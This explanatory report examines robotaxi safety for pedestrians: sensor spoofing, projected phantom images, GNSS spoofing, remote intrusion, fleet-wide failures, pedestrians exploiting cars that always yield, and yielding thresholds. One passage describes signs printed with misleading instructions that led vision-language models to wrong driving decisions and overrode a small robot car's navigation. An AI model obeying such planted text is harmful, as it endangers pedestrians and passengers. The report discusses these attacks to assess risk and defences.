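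These studies refute the claim that having several sensors makes a car immune to attack, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could hide a pedestrian from a working robotaxi. Another review, *SoK* (2025), traces how a lidar attack could lead to a collision. The attack has to hide its target almost continuously and at close range, and the car has to trust its lidar over its other sensors. Sato and colleagues consider the last condition realistic because Level 4 cars rely heavily on lidar. Nobody outside the companies can check this, since no published test appears to have attacked a complete robotaxi with all its sensors running.

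Lidar attacks don't work on Tesla's robotaxis, which rely on cameras, but the cars also have no lidar data to check against if an attacker fools a camera. Tracking objects over time and using overlapping views from several cameras still offer some protection.

### Projected images and written instructions

An attacker can project a picture of a person onto the road. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling face recognition, describes how Nassi and colleagues projected images of pedestrians and road signs to deceive driver-assistance cameras, which mistook the flat images for solid objects. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) points out that such pictures also look real to people, so they exploit what the detector is supposed to do. A detector trained to ignore pictures of people might also ignore some people. Lidar helps more here because it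 measures a flat road where the camera detects a person.

A car that detects a pedestrian who isn't there usually stops needlessly. *PHANTOM* (2025) used a simulator to test images that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, with the car travelling at 20 to 50 mph. The car detected the false object so late that it could only brake hard.

Misleading text on signs could become a hazard if cars start to use AI models that read images and text together. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes a study in which researchers placed misleading instructions on signs in real driving photographs and led general-purpose models to a wrong decision in 81.8% of cases. They also used printed signs to override the navigation of a small robot car in a university corridor. These models were not driving commercial cars, so the figure is weak evidence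 about today's robotaxis. Still, it is a good reason not to let such a model overrule a simpler check for solid objects in the lane.

### A false position

Driverless cars locate themselves by comparing their surroundings with a detailed map, and attackers can interfere with that too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests on real ground vehicles in which false lidar returns shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. All three lidar-based positioning methods tested were vulnerable.

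A false position doesn't hide a pedestrian, since the sensors measure where she is relative to the car. It can still put the car in the wrong lane or on the pavement, or make it look for a traffic light in the wrong place. A car that uses its map to find crosswalks could also fail to yield at one.

Satellite positioning is easier to check, because the car also measures its own movement. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the two to detect false signals that gradually shift the car's reported position. On two sets of real driving data, the method scored 0.95 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. But a skilled attacker can keep the false route consistent with the car's real movements and with the road network, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based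 GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), though this often requires knowing where the car is and where it is going. The paper proposes also checking the positioning data against the car's camera, so that a turn in the data can be compared with the video.

### Breaking in

An attacker who gets into the car's software doesn't need to fool its sensors. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection and disabled its brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A robotaxi is also permanently connected but, unlike the Jeep, has no driver to press the brake pedal.

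Companies say they keep driving controls out of reach. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that the commands to go, stop and steer sit in a central layer "that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", as quoted by Futurism. He also said Tesla pays people to try to break into its cars. Waymo says its remote assistants only respond to requests from the car and never control it directly, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*. Neither statement is independent evidence, and the cars still receive software updates, which could give an attacker a way in.

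Even advice can be dangerous if it is wrong. In Austin, an agent's mistaken answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus, and an intruder posing as an agent could in principle do the same on purpose. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that lawmakers at the February hearing worried about security partly because some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. An agent's location matters less than what the car will do on an agent's advice. If the car still won't drive into a person it can detect, bad advice can make it yield badly but should not stop it from braking.

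### A whole fleet at once

A roadside laser threatens only the cars that pass it, but an attacker who broke into a company's software distribution system could reach every car the company runs. A mistake in a software release could also affect the whole fleet at once, whereas thousands of human drivers would not all develop the same fault on the same day. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

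Average crash rates are very little help in measuring this danger. The usual statistics treat each mile as a separate trial, so 271.3 million driverless miles provide an enormous amount of evidence about failures that affect one car at a time. But for a failure that affects every car at once, the whole fleet is a single trial, however many miles it drives. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public for about six years without a fleet-wide loss of braking. By the same rule of thumb used for encounters, that shows only that such an event happens less than about once every two years.

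An attack could also cause many collisions before anyone reacted. Waymo's cars drive about 550,000 miles a day, or 23,000 an hour on average. In the two invented cases from the beginning, which both fit Waymo's record, an hour in which no car braked for pedestrians would cause about 11 collisions or about 230. The lower figure is for an encounter every 1,000 miles, with people saving themselves half the time. The higher is for an encounter every 10 miles, with people saving themselves nine times out of ten. By comparison, Waymo has reported seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in its entire published record.

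No fleet has failed in this way. The known fleet-wide failures made cars stop where they shouldn't. In spring 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an expressway. Nobody was hurt. Police blamed a system failure and gave few details, according to Info.sk's *Autonómne vozidlá zlyhali*. Engineers want a car to stop when its software fails, but that default doesn't protect anyone if the software is running normally with the wrong instructions.

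The best protection is to keep some part of the braking independent of the main software. A separate controller that brakes for solid objects, and that the main software can't switch off or update, would keep working through many intrusions and faulty updates. Sending each update to a few cars first limits how many a mistake can affect, although an intruder with enough access could skip that step.

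### Making the cars stop

An attacker can abuse a driverless car's caution far more easily than defeat it. In San Francisco, the "tech prankster" Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*). The cars waited for about ten minutes and then left, each charging a $5 no-show fee. Waymo disabled rides within two blocks until the next morning. Despite its headline, Gadget Review's *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* acknowledges that nobody broke into anything.

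In a more troubling case in 2024, two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car without an app, by standing in front of it, and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still, as it should for any pedestrian. A human driver could have edged forward or reversed away, and might have been able to judge whether the men meant harm. Programming a robotaxi to push through people who block it would put ordinary pedestrians at risk, so the safer remedies are a quick link to a human agent, locked doors and a call to the police. Pedestrians who step out just to cross before the car exploit the same caution, usually without meaning any harm.

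Stopped cars can also endanger people nowhere near them. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Remote assistance was overloaded, workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which retells a Fast Company investigation. That jam was unintentional, but a deliberate one could do similar harm and would be much easier to cause than a failure to brake.

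### Has anyone been hit?

One news search and one web search on robotaxi hacking found no reports of an attack causing a driverless car to hit a pedestrian. The searches were broad, not specific to that question, and did not cover court records or companies' own incident files. An attack might also be mistaken for an accident, particularly if the only trace was that a detector missed someone.

The crash record limits how many attacks could have gone unnoticed. Seven pedestrians were injured in crashes with Waymo cars up to June 2026. One was the girl in Santa Monica, whom the car detected as she emerged, according to Waymo. An attack could have caused at most six of the injuries, and there is no sign that it caused any. For now, accidental failures are by far the greater danger to pedestrians. That could change if someone found a motive to attack, even if the cars had no new weakness, and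 a larger fleet is a more attractive target.

### Security rules

UN Regulation No. 155, the strictest widely applied rule, requires carmakers in many markets outside the United States, including the European Union, to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Carmakers commonly use a companion standard, ISO/SAE 21434, to show that they comply. It describes how engineers should build security into the design. China has its own mandatory standard.

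The United States does not apply the UN regulation, and federal cybersecurity guidance for vehicles is voluntary. California makes this guidance partly binding. Hong reports that companies there must show they can monitor, update and maintain their fleets safely while complying with it. American regulators can also treat a security flaw as a safety defect once someone finds it, as they did in the Jeep recall.

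These rules mostly govern how a company manages risk. They don't set a minimum standard for stopping under attack, such as braking for an adult at 25 mph while someone interferes with the lidar. So a carmaker can hold every certificate without showing the public how its cars would perform in the test Sato and colleagues ran.

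## Will pedestrians step out because they expect the car to stop?

A pedestrian can stop a driverless car by stepping off the kerb, without using a laser or a printed pattern. People who trust the car to brake can save time by doing this. If it became a habit, the cars would encounter people at short range more often, and any weakness in their braking would be more likely to get someone hurt.

### A game of chicken

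In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves first loses. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) argues that pedestrians and cars are in much the same situation at a crosswalk. Millard-Ball, then an assistant professor of environmental studies at UC Santa Cruz, adapted the piece from his article in a planning journal. The table shows the crosswalk version of the game when whoever waits loses 10 seconds.

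| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Car loses 10 seconds | Collision |
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 10 seconds | Pedestrian loses 10 seconds |

The pedestrian and the driver each do best by doing the opposite of what the other does. With human drivers, the pedestrian usually waits, even where she has priority, because she has far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball argues that a driverless car removes doubt about whether it will stop. If pedestrians know that it will always give way, their best choice is always to cross.

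In a game of chicken, a player who would rather die than swerve tends to win. Makers can't sell a car that refuses to yield, but a pedestrian can easily act as if she hasn't noticed the traffic. Millard-Ball imagines the result in 2050, with Manhattan gridlocked and children playing basketball in residential streets. He adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to see the person and brake. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), he predicts that once there are enough self-driving cars to make it worthwhile, some people will assert their rights while others let the cars through.

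### When stepping out pays

The pedestrian's choice comes down to a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the car fails to stop and hits her, *C* the cost of being hit, and *g* the time she gains by not waiting. Measuring both *C* and *g* in seconds, crossing pays when

p × C < g

Suppose she would gain 10 seconds by crossing and sets *C*, the loss from being hit, at 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Crossing is then worthwhile if *p* is below one in a million. The value of *C* is debatable because it has to average over everything from bruises to death. A person with 40 years to live would lose more than a billion seconds by dying. If *C* is ten times higher, the threshold falls to one in ten million.

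Waymo's record allows a rough comparison with this threshold. Its cars injured one pedestrian every 39 million driverless miles, and its benchmark for human drivers is one every 2.9 million. The table converts these figures into a risk per encounter, using the same two invented encounter rates as before and assuming that human drivers have encounters as often as Waymo's cars do.

| | One encounter every 10 miles | One encounter every 1,000 miles |
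|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | 0.26 injuries per million encounters | 26 per million |
| Human drivers | 3.4 per million | 340 per million |

In the left-hand column, stepping out is worth the risk in front of a Waymo car but not in front of a human driver, as Millard-Ball predicts. In the right-hand column, it isn't worth the risk in front of either, and the risk with the Waymo car is 26 times too high. The crash record is consistent with both columns, so pedestrians can't use it to judge whether stepping out in front of a Waymo car is worth the risk.

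### Belief and experience

A pedestrian doesn't know *p*, the chance that she will be hit if she steps out, so she acts on her estimate of it. If she believes it is one in ten million when it is really one in 100,000, she will step out to save 10 seconds despite an expected loss of 100 seconds. Doing this three times a day would give her about a 1% chance of being hit each year.

A pedestrian would feel sure that the cars always stop long before her own experience justified it. After 1,000 crossings without a failure, the rule of thumb for failure rates implies only that the chance of a failure at each crossing is probably below three in 1,000. She would need about three million crossings without a failure to show that it was probably below one in a million, which would take more than 2,700 years at three crossings a day.

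The risk also depends on how far away the car is and whether the road is wet. At 25 mph, a wet road lengthens a quick-reacting car's stopping distance from about 14.5 metres to 21 metres. A pedestrian who has learned on dry days that she can step out 18 metres ahead of the car would be hit at about 11 mph in the rain if she were still in its path. This could happen even if the car braked as well as claimed under the stated conditions, because she would be relying on it outside them.

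Parents could also wrongly expect the cars to stop for their children. In TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, Millard-Ball suggests that parents may feel more confident about letting their children play on residential streets. But seeing the cars stop for adults at crossings is weak evidence that they would stop for a child who runs out from behind a parked car.

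### A car that never gets to move

If pedestrians do learn to step out in front of self-driving cars, the first to lose out will be the passengers, whose trips will take longer. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the ride to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a machine that yields to everyone can't move through a crowd at all.

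How bad this gets depends on how busy the street is. Suppose that people step out at random, at an average rate of *λ* per second, that none of them waits for the car, and that each one blocks it for *T* seconds. The car's average wait is then

(e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

When *T* is five seconds, the car waits about 1.5 seconds if one person arrives every ten seconds, 17 seconds if one arrives every two seconds, and more than two minutes if one arrives every second. So on most suburban roads, nobody in the car would notice the delay. Long delays would occur mainly in city centres, outside stadiums and near stations, where a traffic signal can limit them by stopping pedestrians for part of the time.

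Camara and Fox (2022) propose a different solution in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*. They argue that a self-driving car may need to maintain a credible threat, as human drivers do, of hitting a person in its path or causing something less severe but still unpleasant. They call their model of how such a threat could work Sequential Chicken.

### How Sequential Chicken works

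The model divides the two paths into squares that lead to the point where they cross. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If both end up at or next to the crossing point at the same time, the model penalizes each for a crash. Otherwise it penalizes each only for the time the journey takes.

The solution works backwards from the end. When both players are two squares away, every combination of moves leads to a crash, so the expected loss is one full crash. When they are three squares away, they get past each other only if one goes fast and the other slow. Neither can know what the other will choose, so in the balanced solution each goes slow with a probability of about a half, and they crash about half the time. The expected loss at three squares is therefore about half a crash. The calculation for four squares uses that value,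 and so on outwards until every position has an expected loss and a best probability of going slow.

In the full solution, each player becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but the total probability of having yielded never quite reaches one. The threat is the remaining chance that a player never yields. That chance can be tiny, but if it were zero for the car, the pedestrian could go fast every time.

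### A test at 0.2 metres per second

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model on people with a real vehicle, apparently for the first time. They asked 27 volunteers to make 20 crossings each in front of a small, one-passenger self-driving vehicle. Its firmware limited it to 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile per hour. The volunteers had to put one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them in proportion to the vehicle.

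The vehicle ran Sequential Chicken with the crash penalty set to 100 seconds. When it detected a conflict, it selected either full speed or half speed every half-second, and it never selected a stop. A person on board could cut the motors by releasing a switch. According to the printed instructions, volunteers would count as "dead" and fail the crossing if that person had to step in.

Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle won 43%. These figures are weak evidence of who would win on a street, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the vehicle had. This pushes the results towards an even split however people behave.

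The timing of the volunteers' yielding is more informative. Hardly any had given way four metres from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it. The model fits this pattern well if a crash is treated as being as bad as a three-second delay. Taken literally, that value implies that someone would accept a one-in-three chance of contact to save a second. Soni and Fox expect people to consider a real collision as bad as a delay of millions of seconds, and they suggest that the volunteers were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss or trusting the person with the switch.

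Three emergency stops support the second explanation. All three volunteers said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without the safety switch. They acted this way because they trusted something to stop the car, which is a very small-scale example of the behaviour Millard-Ball predicts.

The test was slow and protected. It can show that people negotiate gradually with a moving machine, and that some give way even when it could hardly hurt them, but it can't show what they would risk in front of a car doing 25 mph. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't establish that the threat made people give way.

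### What people say and what they do

Surveys mostly support Millard-Ball. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross?*, showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of a convoy of automated trucks and asked when they would cross. On average, they watched five gaps before crossing and accepted one of 5.35 seconds. Those who trusted the trucks more saw less danger in crossing, and perceived danger had the largest influence on the gap they accepted. Ye and colleagues also list an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to cross in front of automated cars than conventional ones. But respondents in these surveys were only stating what they would do, and they faced no risk of injury if they misjudged.

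*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues in which pedestrians expected fully automated cars always to stop for them, yet behaved no differently around these cars than around cars with human drivers. It also describes a 2016 study by Rothenbücher and colleagues in which most people stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that only appeared to be driverless, though they were more careful when it drove aggressively. The lack of hesitation would be alarming only if people hesitate more in front of ordinary cars at the same spot.

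Recordings of real streets, however, suggest at first sight that pedestrians are more cautious around test cars. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used close encounters from a public dataset covering six American cities. In 411 of them, the vehicle was the sensor-covered test car that made the recordings, and in 2,404 it was an ordinary car nearby. Pedestrians walked at an average of 1.08 metres per second in front of the test car and 1.28 in front of ordinary cars, and they reacted to the test car sooner.

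In simulations by Pu and colleagues, pedestrians gave way in 46% of conflicts with automated cars and 37% of conflicts with human-driven cars. The simulations used models trained on the recordings and produced about 30,000 conflicts of each kind. Even within the simulation, the difference may not mean that pedestrians were more cautious around automated cars. When the car was fast and the pedestrian slow, pedestrians gave way slightly less often to automated cars (74% of the time) than to human-driven ones (78%). When the pedestrian was fast and the car slow, both kinds of car gave way 97% of the time. The overall difference must therefore come from other combinations of speed, or from how often each combination occurred.

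The walking speeds are real observations, but they may have other explanations. The test car may have driven more gently or on different streets, and people may have slowed down to look at its sensors. Most of them had probably never encountered a driverless taxi, so they had had no chance to learn that it stops. A smaller study, *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026), followed 137 adults crossing in front of a test car in Boston and Singapore. People tended to slow down when the car was approaching quickly, but the study's model correctly predicted whether they would speed up or slow down only 58% of the time. The study did not include a comparison with ordinary cars.

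Simulated pedestrians learn to take advantage of cars that yield. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained software pedestrians by rewarding them for crossing quickly and safely. These pedestrians crossed more directly and took less evasive action when traffic yielded more. This confirms that pedestrians have an incentive to rely on cars stopping, but manners, fear and old habits also affect how real people cross.

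So far, people seem less willing to step out in front of driverless cars than their expectations of those cars would suggest. That could change as people get used to them. The most useful evidence would come from filming the same crossings in a city such as San Francisco for several years as the cars become common. Researchers could compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same distance and speed.

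For now, Waymo's injury record is weak evidence that encounters with pedestrians haven't doubled per mile. If they had, and nothing else had changed, pedestrian injuries per mile would have doubled too, which Waymo's latest figures make unlikely. But people who step out deliberately probably do so when the car has plenty of room to stop, so the habit could become much more common before injuries noticeably rose.

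### Should a car keep a threat?

The simplest way to restore the pedestrian's doubt would be to program the car not to stop every time. By the calculation above, a one-in-a-million chance of being hit would cancel out a gain of 10 seconds. If Waymo's cars encountered a pedestrian every 10 miles, they would have had about 27 million encounters so far, and programming in that risk could have caused up to 27 collisions if it had deterred no one. The cars have actually had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian.

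Such a threat would probably not work. Nobody can perceive a risk of one in a million, so the maker would have to advertise the risk or raise it until people saw the results. The threat could also deter only those who understand it. A toddler, a drunk or a blind person who misjudges the traffic would face the same risk without trying to take advantage of anyone.

There is a strong reason to reject any deliberate chance of contact, however small. If a car hit someone this way, its software would be doing what its designers intended, to a person it had detected and could have avoided. Defenders of the idea can reply that cities could not function if every pedestrian were certain that cars would yield. They can also reply that human drivers already pose a larger threat, but a driver who hits someone has usually made a mistake.

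The milder version of the proposal is easier to defend. Camara and Fox allow for a penalty smaller than a collision, such as the car coming uncomfortably close, and the three-second penalty in the later experiment hints that discomfort may be enough to deter most people. A car creeping forward at 2 mph can stop within about half a metre if it responds in half a second. It could therefore creep forward where it has priority, to signal that it is going, and still be able to stop.

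Creeping forward makes the car firmer about when it yields without changing how it brakes. A determined pedestrian could still step out and make it stop, which is an acceptable drawback. The danger is that a manufacturer under pressure to shorten trips might make the car creep faster, or have it creep toward people who have the right of way.

### Fences, fines and slower streets

Cities could instead change pedestrians' incentives. One approach Millard-Ball describes is to remove crosswalks, fence off the pavements and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the law might put most of the blame for a collision on the pedestrian.

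Removing a crosswalk without building a fence could lead people to take more risk. If the detour to the next crossing takes two minutes, a person who steps out saves 120 seconds rather than 10, so she should be willing to accept twelve times the risk. A fence keeps most people out of the road, but it imposes the detour on everyone, including those who would have waited.

Fines can work even if the cars never fail. If *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* the fine, crossing pays only when

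p × C + q × F < g

If a pedestrian has a one-in-500 chance of being fined two hours' pay, or 7,200 seconds' worth, the average fine per crossing is about 14 seconds' pay, which is more than the 10 seconds gained. But pedestrians can't be fined for crossing where they have priority, and in Millard-Ball's account many of those who hold up the cars would be using a right of way they already have.

His alternative is to give busy central streets to people on foot and make cars drop their passengers at the edge. A lower speed limit would give pedestrians some of the same protection. At 15 mph, a quick-reacting car stops in less than half the distance it needs at 25 mph. People might step out more often, but each time the car would be more likely to stop, and a collision would do less harm. A lower limit is the best of these remedies for a crowded street because it still protects people who have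 trusted the car too much.

Passengers might also go back to human drivers. Scientific American describes this as one of Millard-Ball's possible outcomes, in which the time lost waiting for pedestrians outweighs the pleasure of not having to drive.

### Streets with both kinds of car

For many years, driverless cars will share the road with human drivers, who don't stop as reliably. A pedestrian who can't tell the two apart has to consider the average risk. Based on the left-hand column of the earlier table, that average falls below one in a million only when more than three-quarters of the cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball's own article makes a similar point, that people may wait because they aren't sure which cars are automated.

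That protection depends on people staying uncertain. Many can already recognise a Waymo car by its sensors, and may step out in front of it but wait for other cars. The risk rises when they misidentify a car or when stepping out becomes a habit. If someone steps out 1,000 times a year and 100 of those cars have human drivers, then on the same figures, those 100 crossings carry more risk than the other 900 combined.

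This mistake is especially easy to make on two-lane streets. Ye and colleagues list a 2021 experiment by Dommes and colleagues in which an automated car gave way in the near lane while conventional cars approached in the far one. People accepted shorter gaps in that situation. A stopped car can also hide a pedestrian and the next driver from each other, so a pedestrian who crosses because the car stopped may walk into the path of a driver who hasn't seen her.

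A pedestrian might step out in front of a driverless car because she has learned that Waymo's cars stop, and then be hit by a driver in the far lane. If nothing touches the driverless car, her injury would be missing from Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

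## How readily do the cars give way, and can the maker change it?

A driverless car's maker largely controls how often the car gives way to pedestrians. The tyres, brakes and sensors limit how quickly it can stop, but settings in the driving software determine whether it stops for someone who has priority and isn't yet in danger. Engineers can change these settings in a software update, without changing the hardware.

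### What the maker can adjust

Suppose a car is approaching at 25 mph a marked crosswalk that has no traffic light. The software estimates how likely each person near the kerb is to cross before the car passes, and the car yields if any estimate reaches a threshold. The estimates in this table are invented.

| Person at the crosswalk | Estimated chance of crossing | Threshold of 30% | Threshold of 60% |
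|---|---|---|---|
| Woman already walking across | 95% | Car yields | Car yields |
| Man standing still with one foot on the road | 55% | Car yields | Car drives on |
| Girl at the kerb, watching the car | 40% | Car yields | Car drives on |
| Old man with a walking frame, one step back | 35% | Car yields | Car drives on |
| Man with his back to the road, on the phone | 10% | Car drives on | Car drives on |

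Both columns use the same sensors and estimates, but with the higher threshold three people lose their chance to cross. All three are waiting to see whether the car will stop, as parents teach children to do.

The software's prediction that a pedestrian won't cross can also be self-fulfilling. If the man with one foot on the road sees that the car isn't slowing, he stays put. The car's log then shows that he didn't cross, so a test of the software's predictions would count this one as correct.

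One way to choose a threshold is to compare delays. Let *p* be the chance that the person wants to cross, *W* the seconds they lose if the car drives on, and *D* the seconds the passengers lose if it stops. If the designer counts each second of a pedestrian's time as *w* seconds of a passenger's, stopping is worthwhile when

p × w × W > D

If *D* is 6 seconds and *W* is 10, the threshold is 60% when everyone's time counts equally and 30% when a pedestrian's time counts double. So a threshold that looks purely technical can depend on a judgement about whose time matters more. Companies don't appear to publish their thresholds. An end-to-end system may not have an explicit threshold, because the network's behaviour depends on the driving it learned from and what its training rewarded.

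Similarly, if the software considers only people within half a metre of the road, the car will drive past a wheelchair user who waits a metre back to be safe.

The maker also chooses how many seconds ahead of a pedestrian the car must pass when it turns across a crosswalk. A woman four metres from the car's path, walking at 1.2 metres per second, will reach it in 3.3 seconds. If the car needs two seconds to get clear, it would pass 1.3 seconds ahead of her. It goes if the required margin is one second and waits if it is two. If the car creeps forward while it waits, she may hurry or step back, even though it could still stop.

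When the car starts to brake also matters, because people have to recognise that it is yielding. In the data Wang and colleagues compared with their simulated pedestrians, real people started crossing sooner when a car braked earlier and stopped farther back. At 25 mph, a car braking gently at 2.5 m/s² starts to slow 25 metres before it stops. A car that brakes twice as hard stays at full speed for another 12.5 metres, during which it looks just like a car that isn't going to stop.

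### A crosswalk in San Francisco

The best-known test of how driverless cars yield involved one man at one crosswalk. According to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to cross his street in late 2024. He would take one step off the kerb into the marked crosswalk and wait to see whether the car stopped.

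Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes one pedestrian's account. He tried to cross more than 20 times, and the car stopped about three times in ten. Lighter traffic or a second person crossing with him only sometimes got a car to stop. Although the cars often didn't yield to him, he could make them brake by darting into the road.

Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, including forward motion, and consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. A car might also not stop if the cars beside it don't. These criteria are close to the threshold in the example above, and someone who takes one step and then waits gives the software little forward motion to detect. Waymo did not admit breaking any law, but acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians.

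California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk, and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for that person's safety. It also forbids pedestrians to step suddenly into the path of a car that is dangerously close. Fowler says cars must always stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, which slightly overstates the code. Waymo could argue that a man standing still with one foot on the road isn't "crossing". This seems a weak defence, since he is standing still only because he doesn't know whether the car will stop.

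Fowler's result is too imprecise to reliably estimate how often the fleet yields. If cars stopped in exactly six of 20 tries, the 95% interval for the true rate at that crosswalk would run from 12% to 54%. Some of his friends told him the cars were too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools.

Human drivers often don't yield either. Streetsblog USA (2018) describes a University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee study of 364 drivers at 20 intersections without traffic lights or stop signs, where the law required them to stop for people crossing. The other figures in this table come from *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), which analyses how human drivers behaved at intersections without signals.

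| Where | Human drivers who yielded |
|---|---|
| Milwaukee intersections | 16% |
| Roads with a 35 mph limit | 25% |
| Roads with a 30 mph limit | 44% |
| Unmarked crossings | 10% |
| Crossings with wide white stripes | 29% |
| Crossings marked by two white lines | 69% |

The cars in Fowler's test yielded about as often as the human drivers at striped crossings, but those drivers were on different streets and faced different pedestrians. A fair comparison would count how often Waymo cars and human drivers yield at the same crosswalk, with the same person stepping out in the same way. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or repeated Fowler's test. The evidence therefore shows that Waymo's cars don't always yield, despite their excellent injury record, but not that they yield less often than people do.

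### Waiting for the other cars to stop

Waymo's policy is that its cars sometimes don't stop for pedestrians when nearby cars don't. There is a legitimate safety argument for this, because a stopped car can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next lane.

Koopman argues that the cars should instead stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road at a marked crosswalk, because this might encourage other drivers to do the same. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* reports data consistent with his argument, in which 75% of human drivers yielded when an oncoming driver did, compared with 3% when the oncoming driver didn't. Not all of this difference is imitation, since drivers in both directions are more likely to stop for a pedestrian who is easy to see.

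Koopman's policy is better, provided the car stops well short of the crosswalk. If every car waits for another to yield first, pedestrians can't cross. Stopping well short gives the pedestrian and the driver in the next lane a clearer view of each other, and braking earlier makes it more obvious that the car is yielding.

### "Confidently assertive"

Fowler ran his test before most of the reports that Waymo's cars had become pushier. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirms that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says Waymo needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

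In his example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a delivery lorry blocking the lane, as a human driver would. Waymo also says an assertive car blends in and is more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

Residents also noticed changes around pedestrians. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate while he was still in the crosswalk, as soon as he had walked past its front. WDEF reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, watched a Waymo creep forward before a person had finished crossing. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn, and Bindley heard second-hand that a car had rolled through a stop sign. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

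Some later coverage overstates this evidence. The electrive article *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists excessive acceleration at pedestrian crossings among Bindley's examples and says Waymo has confirmed the observations. Bindley reports one man's account of a car accelerating near him, and Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents. Waymo confirmed that it had changed the driving style, but not that its cars now give pedestrians lower priority.

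A company can make its cars quicker to pass a parked lorry, or to take their turn at a four-way stop, without changing when they yield at a crosswalk. Waymo's public reasons for changing how its cars drive mostly concern traffic flow, and they don't explain why a car would need to move off while someone is still in the crosswalk.

Pedestrian injuries per mile don't appear to have risen, though there have been too few to rule out an increase. Waymo's reported crashes of all kinds in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company had also put more cars on the road. Crash reports don't show how often the cars leave someone waiting at the kerb.

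The cars have had trouble yielding to police too. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video from November of a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars on a freeway. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These failures could come from misreading the scene rather than from a more assertive setting, but either way, a car that stops and then moves off too early endangers an officer standing in the road.

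### When the driver chooses the style

Some driver-assistance systems let the driver choose how assertively the car drives. In many cars with adaptive cruise control, the driver can set the distance to the vehicle ahead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving offers a choice of driving profiles, with names that have ranged from "Sloth" and "Chill" to "Assertive" and "Mad Max". Tesla describes them mainly in terms of speed, following distance and lane changes, and it is unclear whether they change how the car yields to pedestrians.

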